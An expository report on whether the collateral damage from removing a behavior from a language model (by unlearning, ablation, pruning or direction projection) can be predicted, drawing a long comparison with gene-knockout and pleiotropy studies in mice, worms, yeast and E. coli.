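# Predicting when removing a trained behavior will damage unrelated capabilities

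## What removing a behavior means, and how damage is counted

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large amount of text. Training gives it abilities its developers want and some they don't. For example, it may produce insults, recite private data or explain how to build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the text behind an unwanted behavior costs too much to do every time, so developers try to delete one behavior or body of knowledge from the finished model while leaving everything else alone. They often succeed at the deletion but damage other abilities too. For example, the changed model may answer ordinary questions less well. This loss is called collateral damage. Some removals cause much more of it than others, and the practical question is whether developers can predict which ones will.

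### Inside a language model

Researchers can remove a behavior by changing a model's weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for each input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the components, each of which takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it.

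Those components are mainly attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads carry information between positions, so one can carry a name from the beginning of a sentence to the end. MLP layers work on one position at a time and transform the information already there. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study closely, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

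Many neurons, each a single number inside a layer, respond to several unrelated concepts. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a shift toward other units, including directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole vector that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues add that finding such a direction does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

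### Four kinds of removal

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) defines a behavior as a body of text on which the model has low loss. Loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so low loss means the model predicts the text well. Removal should raise the loss on that text (efficacy) without raising it on any behavior that doesn't overlap with it (specificity). Taken literally, specificity covers everything else the model can do, and probably no real removal achieves it.

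Work on unlearning instead defines removal in terms of training data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and defines exact unlearning as retraining on the retain set alone. All methods that use less compute approximate that result, and four kinds are relevant to this report.

A weight edit changes chosen weights by a direct calculation. In task arithmetic, for example, a developer trains a copy of the model to show more of the bad behavior, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original's weights. Other edits change a single matrix in a layer that helps the model recall one fact.

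Unlearning by further training lets an optimizer find the change. Its crudest form, gradient ascent, pushes the weights in whatever direction raises the loss on the forget set. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the common remedy, which combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. The optimizer then minimizes

loss on the retain set − α × loss on the forget set,

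where α sets how hard it pushes toward forgetting.

Pruning deletes weights or whole components. Li and colleagues use a similar method that cuts connections between components. GPT-2 small has 11,611 connections among its heads, MLP layers, input and output, and they used a learned mask to select 12 to cut to reduce toxic text.

Projecting out a direction erases one pattern from the activations and leaves the model's components in place. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the activation vector, the new activation is h − (h·r)r, which is perpendicular to r. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe a repeated version in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in the activations, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this with new classifiers on what remains until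 simple classifiers can no longer detect the concept.

### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a model, either to remove a behavior or to test what that part does. Later components still need a value from the part that is off, so zero ablation replaces its output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the average output over some set of inputs.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give the usual argument for replacing a component's output with its mean rather than with zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on the average as a constant background, and zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. They studied how GPT-2 small picks the name that finishes a sentence. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, for example, the next word should be "Mary". Replacing an attention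 head's output with its average over sentences with random names removes the information about which name the head was passing on, but keeps the information that it was passing on a name.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can also overstate the harm of removing it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the harm from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the error caused when later components process the substitute value as a signal, perhaps one that never arose in training. To estimate how much of the harm is spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least harm. On Wang and colleagues' task, for the median component, the harm from that constant was 11.1% of the harm from zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation. Most of the harm measured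 by the standard tests therefore came from the substitute, which is a problem for using ablation tests to forecast collateral damage.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some cases than in others. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off the five heads most important for grade-school math problems in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, reduced math performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. That difference is within the variation between runs, and general tasks lost 1.0% either way. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in image networks. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights, as opposed to activations, with their overall mean has almost the same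 effect as deleting them, because that mean is tiny compared with the weights.

### Counting the damage

The most familiar way to count damage is by the change in a benchmark score. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) uses F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference. On Llama-3.1-8B, an unlearning method called NPO (negative preference optimization) lowered F1 by 22.9 percentage points on the forget set and by 15.8 on the retain set. Another method, GD, lowered F1 by only 1.5 points on the retain set, but also by only 6.3 on the forget set. A damage figure means little without the corresponding forgetting figure, and together they describe the retain-forget trade-off.

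Benchmark scores are coarse, because an answer can become much less likely and still come out right. The increase in loss, which *Confess What You Know* (2026) adopts as its measure, registers smaller changes. Li and colleagues also counted in loss when they compared ways of making GPT-2 small less toxic:

| Method | Toxicity of completions | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after a toxic passage |
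|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Training on both sets | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| 12 connections cut (zero) | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut (mean) | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

Gradient ascent removed the toxicity, but it also removed most of the model's ability to use English. Training on both sets appears to do no damage when the model is tested on ordinary web text, except when that text follows something toxic.

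Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio is perplexity after the removal divided by perplexity before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The logarithm of this ratio is the increase in loss.

To compare removals of different strengths, Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, divide the damage by the forgetting:

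ρ = log(PPL after / PPL before) on kept text ÷ log(PPL after / PPL before) on the forget set

In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, the average perplexity ratio was 5.20 on the forget set and 2.42 on text about distant subjects. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.65 and 0.88, so ρ is about 0.54, meaning that loss rose a little over half as much on the distant text as on the forget set. This ρ is calculated from averages to illustrate the formula and is not one that they report. A ρ near 0 means that the removal was selective. A ρ near 1 means that loss rose about as much on the kept text as on the target, and a ρ above 1 means that it rose more on the kept text.

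The ratio can be misleading when both changes are small. If perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and 2% on kept text, ρ is about 0.4, even though perplexity has barely changed on either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which uses the letter ρ for a different ratio, avoids this problem by first setting aside any model that has barely changed.

A more serious limit is that loss on a text does not capture some behaviors. In the last row of the table, completions became less toxic, but the loss on toxic text fell slightly, as did the loss on web text. The formula would return about 1.4, a value that indicates severe collateral damage, even though the removal did no visible harm. Refusing harmful requests is another such behavior, and counting refusals measures its removal better than perplexity can.

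Perplexity and accuracy can also give different values for the size of a leak. When Su and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to the models from this experiment, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set and 2.9 points on distant subjects, a leak of about 0.3. The logarithms of the matching perplexity ratios give a leak of about 0.5.

Whatever the unit, researchers have to choose the kept text. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, point out that it should in principle include every fact outside the forget target, but that set is vast and nobody has written it down. Researchers can therefore measure damage only on a sample of those facts, and a poor sample can miss the worst damage. They must also choose what to compare against. Most use the original model, but *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts only losses that retraining without the forget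 set would have avoided. This standard is fairer, since some knowledge may depend on the deleted material and would be lost anyway, but it takes more compute because a model has to be retrained.

### What a predictor must do

A predictor of collateral damage can use only what is available before the removal. This can include the texts, the model's activations and gradients on them, and even trial ablations on the intact model. The distance the weights move during unlearning does not qualify, however well it correlates with the damage, because it can be measured only after the removal.

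A predictor also has to work on cases it was not fitted to. Because forget sets on the same subject resemble one another, a predictor fitted to nine sets about football will probably do well on a tenth without having learned anything general. A proper test holds out whole subjects, and a harder one holds out whole models or removal methods.

The third requirement is that a predictor do better than simple baselines. The weakest baseline is to guess the average damage every time. A more telling one is to use a single obvious measure, such as how similar the two sets of text are, because the extra complexity of an elaborate predictor is useless if it only matches that result.

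A predictor can succeed at ranking removals by how much damage they do, or at estimating the amount of damage. Spearman correlation measures the ranking. It is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and around 0 when it is no better than chance. R² measures how close the predicted amounts are to the actual ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average, so perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

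A predictor can rank removals perfectly and still get their ρ values wrong. Suppose that four removals have true ρ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a predictor gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The order is correct, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but every prediction is 0.3 too high, which makes R² −0.8. A developer could use this predictor to choose the safest of the four forget sets, but not to judge whether that set was safe enough.

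### A word from genetics

Interpretability researchers often call an ablation a "knockout", a word from genetics, where it means disabling one gene to see which traits change. The comparison is loose. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes removing an attention head's contribution as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment".

An animal with an ordinary gene knockout develops without the gene, so the result reflects every change this caused during development, and some embryos die. An ablation is performed on a model that has finished training, so it is closer to a conditional knockout, which disables a gene only in a chosen tissue or at a chosen time. Deleting a gene also doesn't require a substitute value, so the spoofing that Li and Janson describe has no obvious equivalent in genetics.

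Gene knockouts also differ from ablations in the unit removed. The gene is a more or less natural unit, whereas a researcher studying a model has to choose whether to switch off a neuron, a head or a direction. Millière and Buckner warn that when many neurons share the work of representing a concept, disabling a few disturbs the whole network's activity and makes the result hard to interpret. Other parts of the network may also compensate. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name into place only when the heads that normally do so are switched off, without any retraining. Unlearning by further training hardly resembles a knockout, because it changes weights throughout the model.

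The experimental design does carry over from genetics, where researchers also disable one thing and then measure many others. Geneticists have far more practice with it, and they call one gene affecting several traits pleiotropy.

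## Pleiotropy: which genes have wide effects when knocked out

The geneticist Ludwig Plate coined the word "pleiotropy" in 1910. He called a unit of inheritance pleiotropic if several characteristics depend on it, as *Phenotypic screening of low molecular weight compounds is rich ground* recounts. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* defines pleiotropy more strictly, as a single mutation affecting several traits. The difference matters because one mutation may slightly weaken a protein while another in the same gene stops the cell from making it. A knockout is the extreme case, and its pleiotropy is the number of traits that differ between knockout and normal animals.

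The number of traits that change when a gene is knocked out resembles the collateral damage from removing a behavior from a model, except that geneticists have no target trait, so they count every change.

### One job or several

People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, lack a properly working version of the enzyme phenylalanine hydroxylase. *A 2-step strategy for detecting pleiotropic effects on multiple longitudinal traits* lists seemingly unrelated results of the disease, including intellectual disability, eczema and defects in skin pigment. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* attributes the disease's many effects to the loss of a single chemical activity. The enzyme turns the amino acid phenylalanine into another one, tyrosine. When this reaction fails, phenylalanine builds up and harms the developing brain, and the skin makes less pigment.

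Other genes have wide effects because their proteins do several separate jobs, which geneticists call type I pleiotropy. In type II pleiotropy, the protein does one job that has many consequences, as in phenylketonuria. According to Zhang (2023), Hans Grüneberg made a similar distinction in the 1930s and called pleiotropy "spurious" if a single gene product caused all the effects. Biologists now count both types as real pleiotropy.

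Type II pleiotropy seems to be more important in metabolism. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* simulates knockouts in computer models of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, and counts the substances needed for growth that the cell then makes less of. About 41% of the genes in these models control more than one chemical reaction, so type I could be common. But knocking out the *E. coli* gene purB, which controls two reactions, reduced the production of 18 substances, while blocking only one of those reactions reduced 16 and blocking only the other reduced 10. Most of the gene's effects therefore come from one reaction with many consequences, and this pattern is typical.

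Whether something can be removed cleanly may depend more on the type of pleiotropy than on the number of traits affected. If a protein has several functions, a more precise intervention might stop one and leave the rest intact. But when many traits depend on the same function, stopping it will affect them all, however precise the intervention is.

### How many traits count as one

Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, showed that just counting defects is misleading because the defects aren't independent. They used data from other researchers, who had silenced 661 worm genes one at a time and checked the embryos for 45 defects during the first two rounds of cell division. Fifty-seven of the genes caused 15 or more defects each when silenced. If the defects had occurred independently, only about one gene would have caused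 that many.

However, many of the defects occur together. An embryo whose nuclei separate wrongly at the two-cell stage is very likely to have misshapen nuclei at the four-cell stage, so counting both defects counts one fault twice. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of defects that mark the loss of one function, such as moving chromosomes correctly, and counted functions instead of defects. More than half of the genes were still pleiotropic by this count, but only 3% affected five or more functions.

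The way researchers group traits can affect the result even more in human data. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares two analyses of UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers' genes and health. One grouped traits into broad domains and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the genome. The other, by some of the same researchers, merged traits that tend to vary together and found pleiotropy in 5.4%. Language model benchmarks pose the same problem, because lower scores on ten math benchmarks may reflect the loss of one ability.

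Testing too few traits causes the opposite error, because a gene with no recorded effects may still affect traits that nobody measured. *The dark genome and pleiotropy* notes that some mouse genes showed one effect or none when researchers disrupted them, and that nobody knows whether more tests would reveal others.

### The mouse knockouts

The best data come from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which is knocking out the mouse's protein-coding genes one at a time and running the same set of tests on each line of mice. Without standard tests, well-studied genes would be tested more and so appear to affect more traits.

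Powell, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, analyzed 5,252 of these knockouts. In 1,372 of them, every mouse without the gene died before weaning, and in another 519 some did. Powell and colleagues set these aside, along with lines that had gone through fewer than five tests. That left 3,268 knockouts:

| Significant changes found | Knockouts | Share |
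|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 11.3% |
| One | 633 | 19.3% |
| More than one | 2,267 | 69.4% |

The paper describes what it counts both as procedures and as single measurements within a procedure, and counting measurements would make it easier for a knockout to reach "more than one". The threshold for a change was strict (a p-value of 0.0001), so the tests probably missed some small effects. The table also leaves out more than a third of the knockouts because they were too harmful, and these may include many of those with the widest effects.

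Most of the surviving knockouts therefore changed more than one trait, but few changed many. Prediction is worthwhile because some genes have much wider effects than others.

### Gene constraint

Powell and colleagues' own predictor was gene constraint, which is how strongly natural selection removes variants of a gene. They assumed that selection does not act on mutations that leave a gene's protein unchanged, and used those mutations to estimate how many protein-changing variants each gene would have without selection. They then counted the protein-changing variants in 67 wild mice. A gene with far fewer than expected is constrained, presumably because mice with the missing variants left fewer descendants.

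They sorted the genes into 100 bins from least to most constrained. Genes in the more constrained bins affected a larger share of the test procedures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. To check that these genes weren't just affecting several versions of the same trait, they counted again using only the broadest categories of mouse traits, which are less closely related to each other. The correlation rose to 0.70.

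Each correlation uses only the median gene in each of the 100 bins, so it ignores how much genes in the same bin differ. A measure can therefore correlate very strongly across bins and still predict poorly for individual genes.

Constraint predicted much less well when Powell and colleagues used it on single genes, to predict which knockouts would kill some or all of the mice before weaning. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lethal gene ranks above a randomly chosen non-lethal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Constraint scored 0.65 on this task and 0.63 at identifying genes whose loss had no detectable effect. An older measure of constraint, which compares species, scored 0.59 on both tasks.

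Some of the error comes from short genes, which may have no protein-changing variants by luck. A deeper problem is that selection removes only variants that reduce the number of offspring, so harm that comes after an animal has reproduced has little effect on this measure. Damaged versions of the human genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 cause cancer in adults, but the mouse versions are among the 9% least constrained genes.

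Barbitoff and colleagues found the same link between constraint and pleiotropy in other data. They used one database of rare human diseases and another of mouse mutants, and compared non-pleiotropic genes with the most pleiotropic quarter. These are the medians for each group:

| Property of the gene | Human, non-pleiotropic | Human, most pleiotropic | Mouse, non-pleiotropic | Mouse, most pleiotropic |
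|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint score (lower means more constrained) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Interaction partners of its protein | 42.5 | 127 | 45 | 101 |
| Biological processes it takes part in | 7 | 11 | 5 | 16 |

The link depends on how one measures constraint. The score here comes from variation among living people. When Barbitoff and colleagues instead used a score for how little a gene has changed across distantly related vertebrates, they found no significant difference between the groups.

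### Breadth of expression

Losing a gene that is expressed (active) in many tissues should do more damage than losing one expressed in few, and Barbitoff and colleagues' data fit this. When they ranked genes by human disease, the most pleiotropic genes were active in a median of 30 human tissues, and genes with no known trait were active in a median of one. When they ranked genes by mouse traits, the medians were 27 and zero.

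The comparison exaggerates how useful breadth is. Barbitoff and colleagues counted a gene as active in a tissue if its expression reached 5 units, but the median mouse gene with no known trait reached only 3.9 units in its most active tissue. Such a gene scores zero for breadth because it's barely active anywhere, so breadth partly reflects the level of activity. It may also reflect the gene's age. *Beyond Mendel* points out that in mice only the most recently evolved genes tend to be active in a single tissue, and young genes could have narrow effects for other reasons.

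Chavali, Barrenas and colleagues (2010), in *Network properties of human disease genes with pleiotropic effects*, made a less extreme comparison, using 3,350 human disease genes and 79 tissues. Genes linked to several diseases weren't active in significantly more tissues than genes linked to one. The number of tissues in which a gene is active may distinguish genes that do almost nothing from genes that do a lot, but not moderately pleiotropic genes from the rest.

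### Interaction partners

Proteins work by attaching to other proteins, and biologists draw these contacts as a network in which each protein is a point and each contact is a link. A protein with many links is a hub. (The nearest equivalent in a language model is an attention head whose output many later components use.)

The table above suggests that the most pleiotropic genes make proteins with two to three times as many partners. But Barbitoff and colleagues found no significant difference when they measured pleiotropy by common human traits, such as blood pressure, instead of by rare diseases and mouse mutants. Chavali and colleagues found a small difference. Proteins from genes linked to one disease had 13.3 partners on average, and those from genes linked to several had 16.3. The gap is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap almost completely. The gap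 was wider, about a quarter of a standard deviation, between genes whose diseases resemble each other (12.7 partners) and genes whose diseases don't (20.4).

Even these differences may come partly from which proteins biologists choose to study. A protein linked to cancer attracts more experiments, and each experiment can add partners to its record. *Positive Selection and Centrality in the Yeast and Fly Protein-Protein Interaction Networks* found that the number of recorded partners rises with the number of publications that mention the protein, with a correlation of 0.65 in one database and 0.55 in STRING, the database that Barbitoff and colleagues used. *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* concludes that studying some proteins more than others, together with experimental errors, can produce the pattern of a few hubs and many poorly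 connected proteins, whatever the true network looks like.

Heavily studied genes can have more recorded partners and more recorded traits and diseases simply because they get more attention. Chavali and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their results. Standard knockout tests correct this bias in the recorded traits but not in the recorded partners.

Some evidence suggests that the link between a protein's number of interaction partners and its pleiotropy is more than an artifact. *An inter-species protein–protein interaction network across vast evolutionary distance* tested yeast proteins against other yeast proteins and against human proteins, which they never encounter in nature. The number of yeast partners correlated with pleiotropy, but the number of human partners didn't. If the correlation arose only because some proteins bind indiscriminately in the laboratory, we would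 expect it with human partners too.

### Why hubs tend to be essential

The longest debate about hubs is about lethality rather than pleiotropy. A yeast gene is essential if the cell can't grow without it. Essentiality measures how severe the damage is, not how many traits change, but the debate is relevant because it concerns why losing a well-connected part is so harmful.

In 2001 Jeong and colleagues reported that yeast proteins with many interaction partners, called hubs, were about three times as likely to be essential as those with few. They proposed that hubs hold the network together, so losing one disconnects other proteins from each other. If this is right, a protein's place in the whole network should best predict whether it is essential. One measure of that place is betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other proteins that run through the protein.

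He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed something much simpler. Suppose that a small fraction of contacts between proteins are vital, and that losing either partner in a vital contact kills the cell. A hub is then like someone holding many lottery tickets. The probability that a protein with k partners is essential is

P = 1 − (1 − α)^k × (1 − β),

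where α is the probability that any one contact is vital and β is the probability that the protein is essential for some other reason.

To estimate α, He and Zhang counted 807 contacts between two essential proteins in a yeast network with 7,356 contacts. They then shuffled the contacts 10,000 times, keeping each protein's number of partners the same, and found an average of 593 between essential proteins. They assumed the extra 214 were vital, which makes α about 2.9%. They estimated β at 12.6%. With these values, a protein with one partner has a 15% chance of being essential and a protein with ten has a 35% chance. As a check, they looked at proteins with no recorded partners, which should be essential only for reasons other than vital contacts. Of these, 11.9% were essential, close to the estimate of β.

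On this account, removing a hub is dangerous because one of its contacts is likely to be vital, not because small losses add up across all of them.

Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested both explanations on up to six yeast networks. They agreed with He and Zhang that Jeong and colleagues' explanation fails. Removing essential proteins broke up the networks about as much as removing other proteins with the same numbers of partners. In the network from published small-scale experiments, the correlation between betweenness and being essential was 0.21, but it fell to 0.003 after they accounted for the number of partners.

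Zotenko and colleagues also rejected the lottery explanation. If vital contacts fall at random, whether one protein is essential shouldn't depend on whether another is, provided the two don't interact, even if they share partners. In the same network, they found 10,777 non-interacting pairs with at least three shared partners. In 6,143 of these pairs, the proteins were either both essential or both nonessential, while He and Zhang's formula predicted at most 5,691. The excess is modest but far larger than chance would produce.

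Essential proteins therefore cluster. Zotenko and colleagues suggest that most essential hubs belong to dense groups of proteins that do one vital job together, such as building ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Depending on the network, 76–85% of the hubs inside these groups were essential, compared with 13–35% of the hubs outside them. However, they selected the groups for having many essential members, which creates some gap by itself. When they repeated the selection after assigning essentiality at random to proteins with similar numbers of partners, the gap was smaller, with 62–70% inside and 25–51% outside, so the selection explains only part of the original gap.

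The correlation that all three groups were trying to explain is itself uncertain. *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules* repeated the analysis on networks from large, systematic experiments, which depend less on what biologists find interesting. A protein's total number of partners did not correlate with whether it was essential in one of these networks, and correlated only weakly in another. In both, the number of partners within the same biological process still correlated weakly with being essential. *Influence of Protein Abundance on High-Throughput Protein-Protein Interaction Detection* identifies another confounder, which is that one common laboratory method finds more partners for proteins that are plentiful in the cell.

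Studies of pleiotropy itself give betweenness a little more support. Zou and colleagues found that worm genes with wider effects tended to have higher betweenness, but most of the correlation came from a few genes. *Information Flow Analysis of Interactome Networks* reports a correlation of 0.60 between its own measure of centrality and pleiotropy in yeast, but this is a correlation across bins of genes, as are the figures for constraint. In *Topology-driven protein-protein interaction network analysis detects genetic sub-networks regulating reproductive capacity*, Kumar, Blondel and Extavour (2020) reduced the activity of 463 genes in fly ovaries, one at a time. Reducing the activity of more central genes was more likely to change the number of eggs or egg-producing tubes, but centrality only weakly predicted the size of the change.

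### What can be known before the knockout

Breadth of expression can be measured entirely in healthy, unaltered organisms, and so can the number of partners if the experiments test all proteins in the same way. Both are predictors in the full sense because they describe how a gene is used without directly measuring what happens when it is missing. Both are also weak, and they overlap because a gene that is active in every tissue has more chances to gain partners. Measuring each predictor separately therefore doesn't show how much it adds to the others.

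Partner counts from published studies are less independent of past knockouts. A gene whose knockout has dramatic effects attracts more research, which finds more partners, so its count may partly reflect damage already observed. Zotenko and colleagues' groups depend explicitly on past knockouts, since nobody can identify a group as essential without first testing some of its members.

Constraint can be measured without knocking out genes in a laboratory, but it is also based on past damage. Mutations have been breaking each gene in wild animals for a very long time, and the missing variants show which breakages did harm. Constraint is therefore a legitimate way to predict that losing a gene will be harmful, but it doesn't explain why. A newly trained language model has no such history. A developer could come closest by running many small trial ablations and recording the harm from each.

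The most direct clue to how widely a knockout will affect an organism would be the effects of losing the same gene in another species. But Barbitoff and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26 between the number of traits linked to each human gene and the number linked to its mouse counterpart. Differences in how doctors and mouse researchers record traits must explain some of the mismatch, but a knockout's effects also depend on the rest of the genome. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* reports that about 85% of these effects differed between two strains of the same yeast.

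## Why the effects of one particular knockout are hard to predict

Constraint, breadth of expression and number of partners give rough odds that losing a gene will have wide effects. But a researcher about to delete one gene needs to know which traits will change and by how much. The most obvious guide is the effect of deleting the same gene in a close relative, and the two-strain yeast experiment tested how reliable that guide is.

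### The same knockout in two strains

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, deleted 100 nonessential genes, one at a time, in two yeast strains, BY and RM, whose genomes differ by about 0.5%. Each gene codes for a transcription factor, a protein that turns the activity of other genes up or down. In each knockout, they measured the activity of more than 5,000 other genes and counted a gene as affected if its activity changed at least 1.2-fold with an adjusted p-value below 0.01.

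In the yeast strain BY, knocking out a transcription factor affected between 1 and 633 genes, with a median of 37. For the median transcription factor, only 15% of these effects also appeared in the strain RM. Across all the factors, 872 of 7,739 effects, or about 11%, were shared. Deleting CRZ1, for example, affected 151 genes in BY, and only 16 of those responded in RM.

The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so Liu and colleagues also sorted the genes into 61 groups with similar activity and counted affected groups instead of genes. The median knockout affected 16 groups in BY, but the effects shared with RM were in only three groups.

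The shared effects fit known biology better than the unshared ones. The deleted factor was known to control the affected gene directly in 10.8% of the shared effects, but in only 1.0% of the unshared ones, which is about the rate for a factor and gene picked at random (0.9%). When the deleted factor normally activates other genes, the shared effects were mostly drops in activity, as expected, whereas the unshared effects went up about as often as down.

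Knowing which genes a factor directly controls would still have predicted very little. Only 162 of the 7,739 effects in BY (2.1%) were on known direct targets. The list of known targets is surely incomplete, but most of the effects probably passed through other genes first, and each of those intermediate steps can differ between strains.

Cell shape was somewhat more consistent. Liu and colleagues photographed the cells and measured 184 traits, such as cell size and the position of the nucleus. For the median knockout, 29.8% of the traits that changed in BY also changed in RM. Some of this overlap may be coincidence, because a knockout that changes most traits in both strains will change many of the same ones by chance. Deleting the gene RFX1, for example, changed 122 of the 184 traits in BY. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 3,786 knockouts in four yeast strains, in which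 only 9–24% of the effects on growth were conserved.

### Evolution or noise

Liu and colleagues propose an evolutionary explanation for the mismatch. A knockout is a mutation that the strain's ancestors never faced. They propose that it disrupts the cell in an unfamiliar way and triggers many useless responses, which depend on the strain's other genes. If a mutation persists for many generations, natural selection gradually removes the harmful responses.

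Liu and colleagues tested this using about 1,000 offspring of a cross between the yeast strains BY and RM, in which other researchers had located DNA variants that affect gene activity. They compared 385 recent variants with 318 older ones and found that 60.5% of the recent variants affected two or more genes, compared with half of the older ones. This fits their account, but they acknowledge that the difference could also arise because variants with many side effects die out sooner. On either account, we should expect wide and erratic effects from a change that nothing else has had time to adapt to, such as removing a behavior from a finished language model.

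The 85% figure probably overstates the real difference between the strains, because an effect counts as shared only if it passes the threshold in both. Suppose every effect were identical in the two strains but each experiment detected only half of them. Half of the effects found in BY would then seem to be missing from RM. Missed effects could explain the whole result only if the RM experiment missed about 85% of the real effects.

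Liu and colleagues give three answers to this worry, but none fully settles it. First, their two replicates of each knockout agreed closely, but they compared whole activity profiles, which would agree closely even if the small changes caused by the knockout didn't. Second, using other thresholds changed the exact share but not the overall pattern. Third, and most convincing, is the difference in direct targets. If the unshared effects were mostly shared ones that the RM experiment missed, more of them should involve direct targets. However, direct effects may also be larger, which would make them easier to detect twice. The 15% would be easier to interpret next to the share of effects that recur when someone repeats the same knockout in the same strain.

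### Compensation

One reason a knockout's effects depend on the rest of the genome is that other genes can take over the lost function. The simplest case is a duplicate gene. Evolution often copies genes, and if both copies still do similar work, deleting one may do little harm. The same deletion could be serious in a strain whose second copy is weak or missing. A cell may also reach the same product through a different series of chemical reactions. (The backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate in a similar way.)

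Alzoubi and colleagues (2018), in *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, estimated how much difference rerouting can make by running each of their simulated knockouts under two assumptions. Under the first, no reaction could run faster than it does in a normal cell, so nothing could compensate. Under the second, all the remaining reactions could adjust freely. Among genes that matter for growth, these are the average numbers of substances affected:

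| Organism | Substances needed for growth | Affected without rerouting | Affected with free rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 50 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Yeast | 35 | 12.1 | 9.3 |

Soon after a knockout, a real cell falls somewhere between the two, because an alternative pathway may need enzymes that the cell isn't making yet. The measured damage can therefore depend on how long after the knockout the researcher measures it.

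Compensation can also hide how important a gene is. In synthetic lethality, a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both. Some cancer drugs exploit this in tumor cells without a working BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. These cells are bad at repairing certain DNA breaks and depend on an enzyme called PARP to limit the damage. A drug that blocks PARP can kill them while sparing most healthy cells, which still have a working copy of the gene.

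Single knockouts can't reveal this kind of dependence, because each gene looks dispensable while the other is present. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a genome with 20,000 genes has about 200 million pairs. Anyone who removes several things in succession faces the same difficulty. Each removal may look safe when tested on the intact system, but the combined damage may not equal the sum of the damage from each removal alone.

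### Partial and full loss

Most harmful mutations in nature weaken a gene without disabling it. In simulations, Alzoubi and colleagues lowered the maximum rate of each gene's reactions from 100% of normal to zero in steps of half a percentage point. For about 80% of the growth-related genes in *E. coli* and 92% of those in yeast, the number of affected substances rose as the gene got weaker, typically in about a dozen jumps.

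The number of affected substances rises in jumps because those that need most of a reaction's capacity run short first. The effects often spread through molecules such as ATP, which supplies energy to many unrelated reactions. When the simulation supplied such molecules without the cell having to make them, 87.4% of the pleiotropic genes in yeast and 55.3% of those in *E. coli* affected fewer substances.

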